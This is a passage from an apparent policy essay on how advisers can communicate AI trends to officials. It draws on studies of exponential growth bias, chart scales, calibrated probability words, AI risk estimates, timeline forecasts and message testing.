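The model also predicts that the error depends on the period an adviser uses to describe the growth. Even biased people get growth over a single period right, as three quarters of the participants did, and err only when it compounds over several. Suppose a quantity doubles every six months for five years. The halfway thinker expects it to grow by a factor of 63 if the adviser describes ten doublings, and by about 105 if the adviser says that it quadruples every year. If the adviser says that it grows a thousandfold in five years, the listener has nothing to compound.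 Lenders, by contrast, have an interest in quoting short periods. A leading British payday lender advertised its loans at "1 percent per day", which leaves a borrower owing nearly 38 times the loan after a year, before fees.

Levy and Tasoff fitted the model to savings that grew at rates such as 4%, 10% or 13% a period, so applying it to repeated doublings is an extrapolation. They also tested whether a graph would help. After the first ten questions, 185 participants received one that showed how $100 would grow at the relevant rate over any period they chose. The graph made some answers almost trivial to find, but these participants did no better than the rest. Levy and Tasoff suspect that people who could have used the graph already had their own tools. Many who needed it may also have ignored it, since so few reported using a calculator.

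### Doubling times and deadlines

COVID-19 gave researchers a reason to look for better ways to correct misjudgments of exponential growth. For *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) surveyed 459 students outside science and engineering in late March 2020, while Switzerland's schools and non-essential shops were closed. Without calculators, the students answered questions about an invented epidemic that starts with 974 cases. Some read that cases grow by 26% a day and others that they double every three days, which is nearly the same growth. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, or almost exactly ten doublings, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The students also judged measures, such as hand-washing and distancing, that would slow growth to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days.

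| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given a daily growth rate | Median answer, given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many cases after 30 days? | About 1 million | 15,000 (90% too low) | 256,000 (67% too low) |
| How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days (42% too long) | 30 days (21% too long) |
| How many cases would the measures prevent in 30 days? | About 985,000 | 8,600 (94% too low) | 82,000 (87% too low) |
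| How much time would the measures gain? | About 50 days | 60 days (44% too short) | 50 days (36% too short) |

The percentages give the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it. Doubling times raised the median estimate of cases seventeenfold, but only to a quarter of the true number. The formula above gives an α of about 0.3 for the median without doubling times and 0.75 for the median with them. Compounding over ten periods instead of thirty explains little of this difference, since a person with an α of 0.3 would still expect only about 20,000 cases after ten doublings. A more likely reason is that people can double a number in their heads but cannot add 26% thirty times.

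Asking students about time helped even more. Part of this advantage comes from the question itself, because being wrong by a factor of four in cases is equivalent to being wrong by only six days. But the errors were also no longer mostly in one direction. For the slower epidemic, where the correct answer was 80 days, the median answer among students given a doubling time was also 80, so they were not simply guessing a month.

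An adviser who follows this result would give the doubling time and then the date at which the trend reaches a threshold that matters. The date depends on all the assumptions described earlier, but an official will probably misjudge it less than a growth factor. The adviser would also describe measures that slow growth by the time they gain. When students judged such measures before forecasting cases, about 70% estimated a smaller benefit than the difference between their own two forecasts, so they undervalued slower growth by more than the bias alone would predict. "This would give us another year" is easier to judge correctly than "this would cut the total by three quarters", although the two are equivalent for a quantity that doubles every six months.

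### Warnings and intermediate steps

Schonger and Sele give reason to doubt that telling people about the bias would correct it. Among the students who estimated cases, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought other participants had guessed too low, but most of them had already made the same mistake in their own estimates.

A warning worked better in the second of three studies reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020). Each study involved more than 500 American adults, according to a news release republished by Therapy Toronto. In the first, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by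 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues link this to President Trump's public focus on the low early numbers, so participants' estimates may also have depended on whom they listened to.

In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. This group drew a more accurate curve than the control group and expressed more support for social distancing. The control group read neither the warning nor the doubling time, so the study can't separate their effects. Since awareness seems to have helped so little in Switzerland, the doubling time may account for most of the improvement.

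The third study avoided this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Half the participants estimated the number 15 days ahead in one go. The others worked up to it at three-day intervals, so each step covered one doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher, and they too supported distancing more. A statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates accounted for the extra support.

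This is the best evidence that correcting the bias can change what people want governments to do, but it has limits. Lammers and colleagues report that the differences in support were statistically significant (*p* = 0.019 and 0.024) but not how large they were. They also note that earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and suggest that people were more receptive this time because the epidemic threatened them and filled the news. AI is a more distant concern for most officials, so the same exercise may affect them less.

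### Linear or logarithmic charts?

A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. A logarithmic chart should therefore help readers see where growth leads, if they understand the scale.

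Many readers do not understand logarithmic scales. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of US deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. Their regression results imply that 84% answered correctly with the linear chart and 41% with the logarithmic one. When the data came from a made-up infection, so that participants could not rely on news reports, the figures were 92% and 10%. People who saw the linear chart also predicted the next week's deaths better, though only about 41% of their predictions were accurate, compared with 30% in the logarithmic group.

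But Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that logarithmic charts improved predictions. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several invented outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Estimates from logarithmic charts were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day, and better than those from linear charts when it averaged 34%. For faster outbreaks, estimates were worst when the linear axis extended far enough to fit a more advanced epidemic, which made the early growth look flat. A linear chart of AI time horizons has the same problem, because once the axis extends to 12 hours, systems that managed only a few minutes all appear to be at zero.

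The two studies differ in ways that probably explain the conflict. Hutzler and colleagues first explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers, then showed them outbreaks that grew nearly exponentially. Romano and colleagues gave no explanation and showed US deaths, whose growth had slowed by then. They also asked in which week the absolute increase was larger, which is hard to see on a logarithmic scale. How much an explanation helps may depend on the reader. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a 2023 study with Lithuanian participants, people with more mathematical education learned more from a short training, although they had done no better before it. An adviser who has two minutes with a minister should probably use a linear chart or a few numbers, and keep the logarithmic chart for staff who can ask what the axis means.

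It is much less certain that a chart's scale changes policy views. Romano and colleagues conclude that it does, but their two groups did not differ significantly in their support for closing businesses, the date on which they would reopen them, their willingness to wear masks or their support for a tax to pay for masks. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, such as how worried people were and how well they had understood the chart. Participants gave those answers after seeing the chart, so the chart may have influenced them, and adjusting for them can then create differences that random assignment had ruled out.

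Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues also found no effect in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (2020). They surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. A third saw a linear chart of cases, a third saw a logarithmic one and a third saw no chart. All three groups supported confinement equally and expected it to last equally long. More than half already gave confinement the highest possible score, which left little room for a chart to raise support. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had made up their minds or had already seen many such charts. Romano and colleagues cite another American experiment that did find an effect on policy preferences, so the question remains open, but an adviser should not expect to persuade policymakers by changing a chart's axis.

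### Underestimating AI

People might expect too little of AI because they misjudge exponential growth, or because they reject conclusions they dislike. Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) tested both explanations. The University of Kansas's summary, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, describes two experiments with several hundred Americans about life with AI decades from now. In one question, participants imagined that AI systems would match human intelligence in 20 years and rated how positive they felt about that future.

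Meikle and Bonner conclude that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate future AI capabilities. They also found that people rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even after predicting the growth rate themselves. If that is right, helping people calculate growth correctly won't be enough, because they may still refuse to believe the result.

Such numbers are easy to get wrong, as the summary itself shows. It compares a billion dollars with a penny doubled 64 times and gives the penny's final value as "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

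The experiments cannot show that participants were wrong about AI. Schonger and Sele could calculate the correct number of infections, but nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do in 20 years. Calling a forecast too low assumes that growth will continue and that it will produce the capability in question. Meikle bases his case on AI having progressed exponentially "in tandem with computing speed". A participant who seems to reject the implications of her own growth rate might accept that computers will keep getting faster and doubt only that intelligence will follow.

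### Would officials make the same mistake?

Most of these studies tested students, online volunteers or members of survey panels. Hutzler and colleagues cite the 1975 experiment as evidence that political decision makers also grossly underestimate growth, and Lammers and colleagues cite studies that found the bias in people with mathematical training or experience of growth processes. Officials therefore probably share the bias. But a minister rarely has to extrapolate a series without a calculator or help from staff. The experiments provide little evidence about what she would remember from a briefing or whether a doubling time would change her decision.

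Even if officials have this bias, it explains a low estimate only when the quantity keeps growing exponentially. The epidemic soon stopped doing so. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues used a warning that US cases kept doubling every three days. By late April, US deaths were taking about two weeks to double, according to figures in Romano and colleagues' study. Someone who predicted in March that growth would slow would have looked biased compared with a simple extrapolation, but would have been right. Participants who saw the logarithmic chart in April tended to predict too many deaths.

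Experts dispute whether AI progress will stay exponential, so an official who expects less growth than the trend implies may have good reasons. Suppose an adviser tells her that a quantity doubles every six months, and she expects it to grow about 63-fold in five years. She may have accepted all ten doublings but misjudged their total effect, like the halfway thinker in the formula. Or she may have done the arithmetic correctly but expect growth to stop after six doublings, for a factor of 64. The adviser can't tell which from her answer alone. If he wrongly assumes that she misjudged the growth, he will explain compounding to someone who already understands it and leave her doubts about the trend unanswered.

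An adviser can find out whether an official misjudges exponential growth or expects it to stop sooner by asking her how large the quantity would be after ten doublings and how many doublings she expects. If she gets the size wrong, intermediate steps and dates should help. If she expects fewer doublings than the adviser does, she needs evidence about chips, money and research, and she may have some of her own. Writing out the steps helps in both cases. If the adviser lists the doublings of a 12-hour time horizon as 24, 48, 96 and 192 hours, with a date beside each, the official can see how quickly the numbers grow and say at which step she expects them to stop.

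## How should an adviser express uncertainty: in words, numbers or ranges?

An adviser and an official who agree on the arithmetic of a trend still have to discuss how likely it is to continue. Advisers usually use words such as "likely", "possible" or "a real risk", but in 1951 American intelligence analysts discovered that they disagreed among themselves about what such words meant.

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had understood much lower odds. Kent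 then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had agreed on the wording while holding very different forecasts, and Kent began to wonder how many of their earlier estimates had the same fault.

Officials still use the kind of phrase Kent complained about. In January 2022, President Biden said there was a "distinct possibility" that Russia would invade Ukraine. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an invasion that year at about 45%. Nobody could tell from Biden's words whether he thought the chance was higher or lower than that.

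Kent's remedy was a short list of terms, each with odds attached. His first version had eleven terms, but he decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. The second had five, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) through "probable" (75%, give or take 12) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). He reserved "possible", unmodified, for important events whose odds analysts could not state from the evidence.

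Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would not notice the careful choice of words. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He gave up trying to get the chart printed in every estimate.

### Two scales in use today

Calibrated language is a fixed set of words, such as "likely", each tied to a stated range of probability. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick", which the UK government says Defence Intelligence first developed in the early 2000s. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (UK government, 2025) gives the current version. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has its own scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea,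 Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out its rules.

| UK yardstick | Probability | IPCC scale | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
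| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

A 15% chance is "highly unlikely" in a British intelligence assessment but only "unlikely" in an IPCC climate report, so an official who reads both could easily confuse the two scales. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so everything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas a British analyst who writes "likely" means no more than about 75%. If an adviser on AI borrows these words without saying which scale they come from, readers can't tell what probabilities the adviser means.

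The two bodies also disagree about when to use numbers. British analysts use words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. When authors have enough information, the IPCC tells them to give a probability range, such as 90–95%, or a full distribution instead of words.

Both systems separate the probability of an event from the strength of the evidence behind it. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on their sources, how rigorously they analysed them, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also explain what would raise the rating. IPCC authors judge the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, and they must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. An adviser might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to AI transforming the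 economy by 2035, but new evidence could change the second estimate far more easily.

The IPCC's rules become stricter as claims become more precise. If scientists know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, they may state their confidence but not a probability. They may assign a probability to an event only if their confidence is high or very high, and they must explain their assumptions. Under these rules, an adviser could probably give a range for the recent doubling time of AI time horizons, which METR has measured, but would struggle to justify a single probability for the year in which AI matches human experts. Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC's probability terms fit neither the frequentist nor the Bayesian meaning of probability, because the IPCC uses both kinds of statistics. He thinks the terms express only how compatible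 the evidence is with a hypothesis.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that group members write down their own estimates before discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it. This would have helped Kent's board. A panel drafting a statement on AI could do it in five minutes and would learn whether members who agree on the wording have estimates as far apart as 20% and 80%.

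### Do readers understand the words as intended?

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the IPCC scale on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. They read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. Some saw only the words, while others could click a button to see the IPCC's table of definitions.

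Letting people consult the IPCC's table of definitions raised the share of answers that lay wholly within the official ranges from 6.1% to 13.5% across the four main terms. For "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%, the share was only 3.1% without the table and 6.0% with it. This test is strict, since an answer of 85–95% fails it. But 27% of the people who could consult the table gave a highest value below 90%, so their ranges lay entirely outside the official one.

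The results for "unlikely" are harder to interpret. To get enough examples, Budescu and colleagues rewrote several sentences, which produced double negatives such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". The double negatives may have caused some of the errors, but readers also misunderstood the sentences with "very likely", which had none.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study, which collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Half the participants saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and their answers were closer to the IPCC's meaning and varied less between languages. *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a FERN news item about the study,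 reports that 27% of people understood the terms as intended, rising to 40% with the numbers, so most people still gave a different value when the sentence included the right one. One of the researchers thought participants' opinions about climate change had influenced how they read the sentences.

Changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage also helps. Budescu's team derived new ranges from what Americans said the words meant in daily life, then checked them against answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a CIA article, had already argued that if two thirds of writers and readers think "probably" means between 6 and 8 chances in 10, that is its most useful definition. The British yardstick's terms and ranges are also meant to match an average reader's understanding as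 closely as possible.

Officials tend to read probability words as closer to 50% than an adviser on AI intends. If she calls a disaster with a 5% probability "very unlikely", they will probably imagine something more likely than she means. If she calls a trend "very likely" to last another year, they will probably be less sure of it than she is. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also interpret a word differently when the consequences are severe, as they are in much of the debate about AI. Kent noticed a related problem with important events that have a 30% chance of happening. His chart called them "improbable", which sounded far more dismissive than he wanted, so he recommended using a few more words to describe them. An adviser can instead write "there is a 30% chance", which is short and doesn't need a chart to define it.

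The research supports putting the number in the sentence each time, because few people make good use of a table elsewhere in the document. British intelligence assessments include the yardstick for reference, much like the less effective separate table. Officials who see it every week may remember it better than volunteers in Illinois who saw the IPCC's table once, but most officials who receive advice on AI don't read intelligence assessments that often.

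### Do numbers cost an adviser trust?

An adviser who worries that a wide range will make her look ignorant can take some reassurance from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which found that admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The paper reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. They read short texts in the style of news articles on subjects such as climate change and immigration, which expressed the uncertainty in words, as a numerical range or not at all. People's existing beliefs about a subject affected whether they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

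*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures. In a survey of 10,519 people, a numerical range may have made the figure seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier work on environmental health risks, in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% as a sign of the opposite. At that rate, two to four members of a committee of twenty might think less of an adviser for giving a range.

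These studies mainly concern facts that someone could in principle establish, such as the current number of migrants, and their ranges are usually narrow. A forecast that AI will reach a given level between 2027 and 2050 is much vaguer, and officials might lose more confidence in an adviser who offers it. Also, the trust experiments tested members of the public, who didn't have to make any decisions.

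Experiments with professionals are rarer. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the common objection that numbers make decision makers too bold. They gave national security professionals descriptions of possible operations, with the chances given in words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. But when professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. The danger of false precision thus seems to lie more with the person who produces the number than with the official who receives it. An adviser can reduce this danger by practising on questions with known answers.

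The problem with ranges is that policymakers may ignore them. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examines how policymakers, practitioners and researchers responded to results from evaluations of development programmes. Participants tended to ignore confidence intervals, and they changed their minds more after good news than after bad. Vivalt and Coville conclude that policymakers may therefore favour programmes whose results vary widely, because such programmes occasionally produce an impressive figure.

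If officials treat AI forecasts in the same way, adding an interval in brackets will achieve little. A minister who hears METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 with its wide interval will probably remember only "about five hours". The adviser could instead describe the ends of the range as two separate cases: the system may struggle with tasks that take a person two hours, or it may manage tasks that take two or three working days. The minister can then ask whether her decision would differ between the two.

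### Should governments use probabilities of AI catastrophe?

Everything so far assumes that the adviser has a probability worth communicating. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that nobody has one for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these estimates lack any justification that a government could give to people burdened by its decisions. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

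A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of the comparisons suggested for AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also rely on a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, though nobody has observed one, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size with frequency. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory exists for either.

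That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, but a quarter of them said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

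A good record on other questions cannot show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so she overstates every rarer risk, including those of one in a million. If ε is her floor of 0.01, the two forecasts differ only on events rarer than this, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events the average difference in a standard logarithmic score is also about ε, so the gap over all events is about ε². Random variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, which is more than any forecaster will ever make. With the Brier score, the other common scoring rule, it takes about a trillion.

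The argument about scoring is convincing, but it applies only to rare events. It would not help someone decide between 3% and 30%, or excuse a forecaster who often assigned 20% to things that never happened.

Officials may also misinterpret the numbers they receive. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate was at least about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

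Defenders of forecasting reply that officials can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state it. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would reduce the probability *p* of a loss *L* by a fraction *r*. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, it is worth adopting if

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

An official who rejects the measure because it costs too much acts as if *p* were below that threshold, even if she has never named a figure. If she says only that the risk is "negligible", nobody can check whether she means one in a hundred or one in a million, or later ask what changed her mind. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say.

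The formula also shows when the disagreement matters. Suppose officials count a catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, about a year of world output, and a measure would reduce its probability by one hundredth of its current level. If the measure costs $1 billion, the threshold is 0.1%, and both the median AI expert and the median superforecaster would approve it. If it costs $20 billion, the threshold is 2%, and the median AI expert would still approve it, but more than three quarters of the superforecasters would refuse. Officials can therefore agree on cheap measures without settling the probability, but their decision on a costly one may depend entirely on whose estimate they accept.

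However, the formula also needs a value for *r*, which is at least as much of a guess as *p*. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make matters worse, *r* is negative and no probability of catastrophe could justify them. Much of the argument about probabilities is about whether the proposed measures would work. Another reader of the essay pointed out that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, whereas an estimate of AI risk can't, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. An official who hears "5%" should ask what the forecaster assumed governments and companies would do.

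Better forecasts wouldn't settle who has to prove their case, because that is a disagreement about political principle. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict people's freedom, and they say this is why they examine reasons for overestimating the risk but not for underestimating it. Someone who sees the release of a powerful AI system as imposing a risk on other people would put the burden on the company releasing it.

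Their argument is strongest against using one number to justify an expensive or coercive rule. A minister who told companies to stop training models because "experts say 3%" could not explain why she had chosen that figure over 0.38%. The reply is strongest when officials are comparing cheap precautions or want a record of their reasoning. In either case, an adviser can report, without endorsing any of the figures, that a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, a quarter said 0.25% or less, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between them. This gives officials more information than Kent's "possible" would, and still makes clear, as he intended, that the odds are unknown.

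The two sides disagree less about nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, but they warn about how the questions define these events. They accepted a 96% Metaculus forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, because the question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought the forecast had little bearing on anything governments care about.

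### A median date rewritten as a range

Advisers also have to express uncertainty about timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) that the debate between "short" and "long" timelines obscures how unsure most forecasters are. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and whom many associate with very early dates. Kokotajlo's median year for AI that equals or beats the best human experts at nearly all mental work is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives by about 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then.

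Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five. He imagines a clever policymaker who grasps Kokotajlo's whole distribution and says that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen", since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord considers this a good summary, but admits that it understates the information in the forecast. He is right, because the distribution puts 28% on the current presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. That gives policymakers a reason to treat the next eight years as more important than the eight after them.

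These figures lead to different decisions than "2030" does. The table applies them to four invented measures, assuming that each must be in place before such AI arrives and that work could start in late 2026.

| Measure | With "2030" | With Kokotajlo's range |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency response plan that takes a year to prepare | Can wait until 2028 | Start now, because there is a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029 |
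| A law that takes three years to pass and implement | Just in time | May well be too late, so officials also need steps they can take under existing powers |
| A corps of inspectors that takes six years to train | Too late to bother | A 37% chance that they are ready in time, so it may be worth the cost |
| A temporary rule that expires at the end of 2030 | Lasts long enough | About an even chance that it expires too early, so it needs a way to renew it |

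The single date wrongly makes the emergency plan look less urgent and the inspectors look useless. Ord uses his own work to show why slow projects can still be worthwhile. He believes there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord's median is 2038, which would give the inspectors a much better chance of being ready than Kokotajlo's figures would.

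Ord expects that many ministers given a range of dates will choose whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because experts also find it credible that it won't. Officials may also wait for the uncertainty to clear, although Ord doubts that it will before the events arrive. An adviser can make both mistakes harder to make by matching each part of the range to a decision, as in the table.

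Few officials will study a probability distribution, so the adviser needs to summarise the forecast in a sentence. In the discussion under Ord's essay, a reader said that people seemed to find "between 2030 and 2040" vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying instead that "leading AI forecasters can't rule out it happening before 2030", but that they expect it will "probably" arrive before 2040. This wording is short and honest, and it gives officials a reason to prepare early without promising anything by a particular year.

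Kent would have objected to the first half, because "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 40%. The forecasts behind it are more informative. Kokotajlo's chance of arrival before 2030 is between 28% and 50%, while Ord's is probably below 20%. "Probably" works better, since Kokotajlo gives 76% by January 2037 and Ord a little over 50% by 2040. But "leading AI forecasters" suggests more agreement than exists. Ord's essay cites Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The sentence also leaves "it" undefined, so an official who reads the sentence out of context won't know which kind of AI is meant.

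A version for a US department might read:

> Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will match the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting it early, sees roughly a one in four chance that it happens before the next president takes office in January 2029, and roughly a one in four chance that it happens after January 2037. The department needs an emergency plan it could use next year, and it should still train staff who will not be ready until 2033.

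This is more than three times as long as Ord's sentence, and a minister may remember only the two one-in-four chances. She would still learn more from those than from "2030". The wording also relies on one forecaster, so an official could mistake his spread for the whole field's. If there is room for another line, the adviser should add Ord's median of 2038, which puts much of the probability after the next two presidential terms.

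## Which messages move the public and lawmakers?

An official who understands a forecast may still do nothing about it, because she has other problems that her voters care about more. People who want early action on AI have therefore tried to find out which messages make the public demand it and lawmakers support it. Some have compared messages in surveys, while others have briefed lawmakers or their staff and published what they learned. The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. In the most detailed message test, warnings of human extinction did worse than any other theme, yet more than 100 British parliamentarians have signed a statement that mentions extinction.

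### Does an earlier date increase support for action?

Much of the argument about timelines assumes that people will want more from their government if they think AI will affect them sooner. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), using a March 2024 survey of 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

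Forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that read a forecast, when combined, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news release about the study, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result or with the article's abstract.

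The release suggests that 2060 may have sounded more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. But many Americans seem to find very early dates believable. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that the median respondent in a US survey expected artificial general intelligence in two years. If the experiment's participants had similar expectations, the 2026 forecast would have added little to what they already believed. The 2060 result may also be due to chance, since the study compared three forecasts on several outcomes. Even if the 2060 forecast raised worry, the study does not show that it raised worry more than the other forecasts did.

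Menon and Zhang relate their findings to other research in which making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that made distant risks feel closer by helping people write a story about how a policy risk might affect their own lives. But it warns that personal stories can draw attention away from politics, because earlier research found that accounts of individual cases may leave people's attitudes to the wider system unchanged. For example, a woman who vividly imagines losing her job to AI may decide to retrain without wanting a new law.

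An adviser who spends most of a briefing arguing for 2028 over 2035 may therefore be spending that time on something that barely affects support. The date still matters for planning, because an official needs to know whether an inspector who takes six years to train will be ready in time. The experiment is also weak evidence about officials, since it tested members of the public who read one short text and had no decision to make.

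### Jobs and children first, extinction last

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival).

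Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything as important. A simple version of the score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, so the averages should be fairly precise.

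Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and their three scores varied least, so the theme seemed to work however the researchers worded it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

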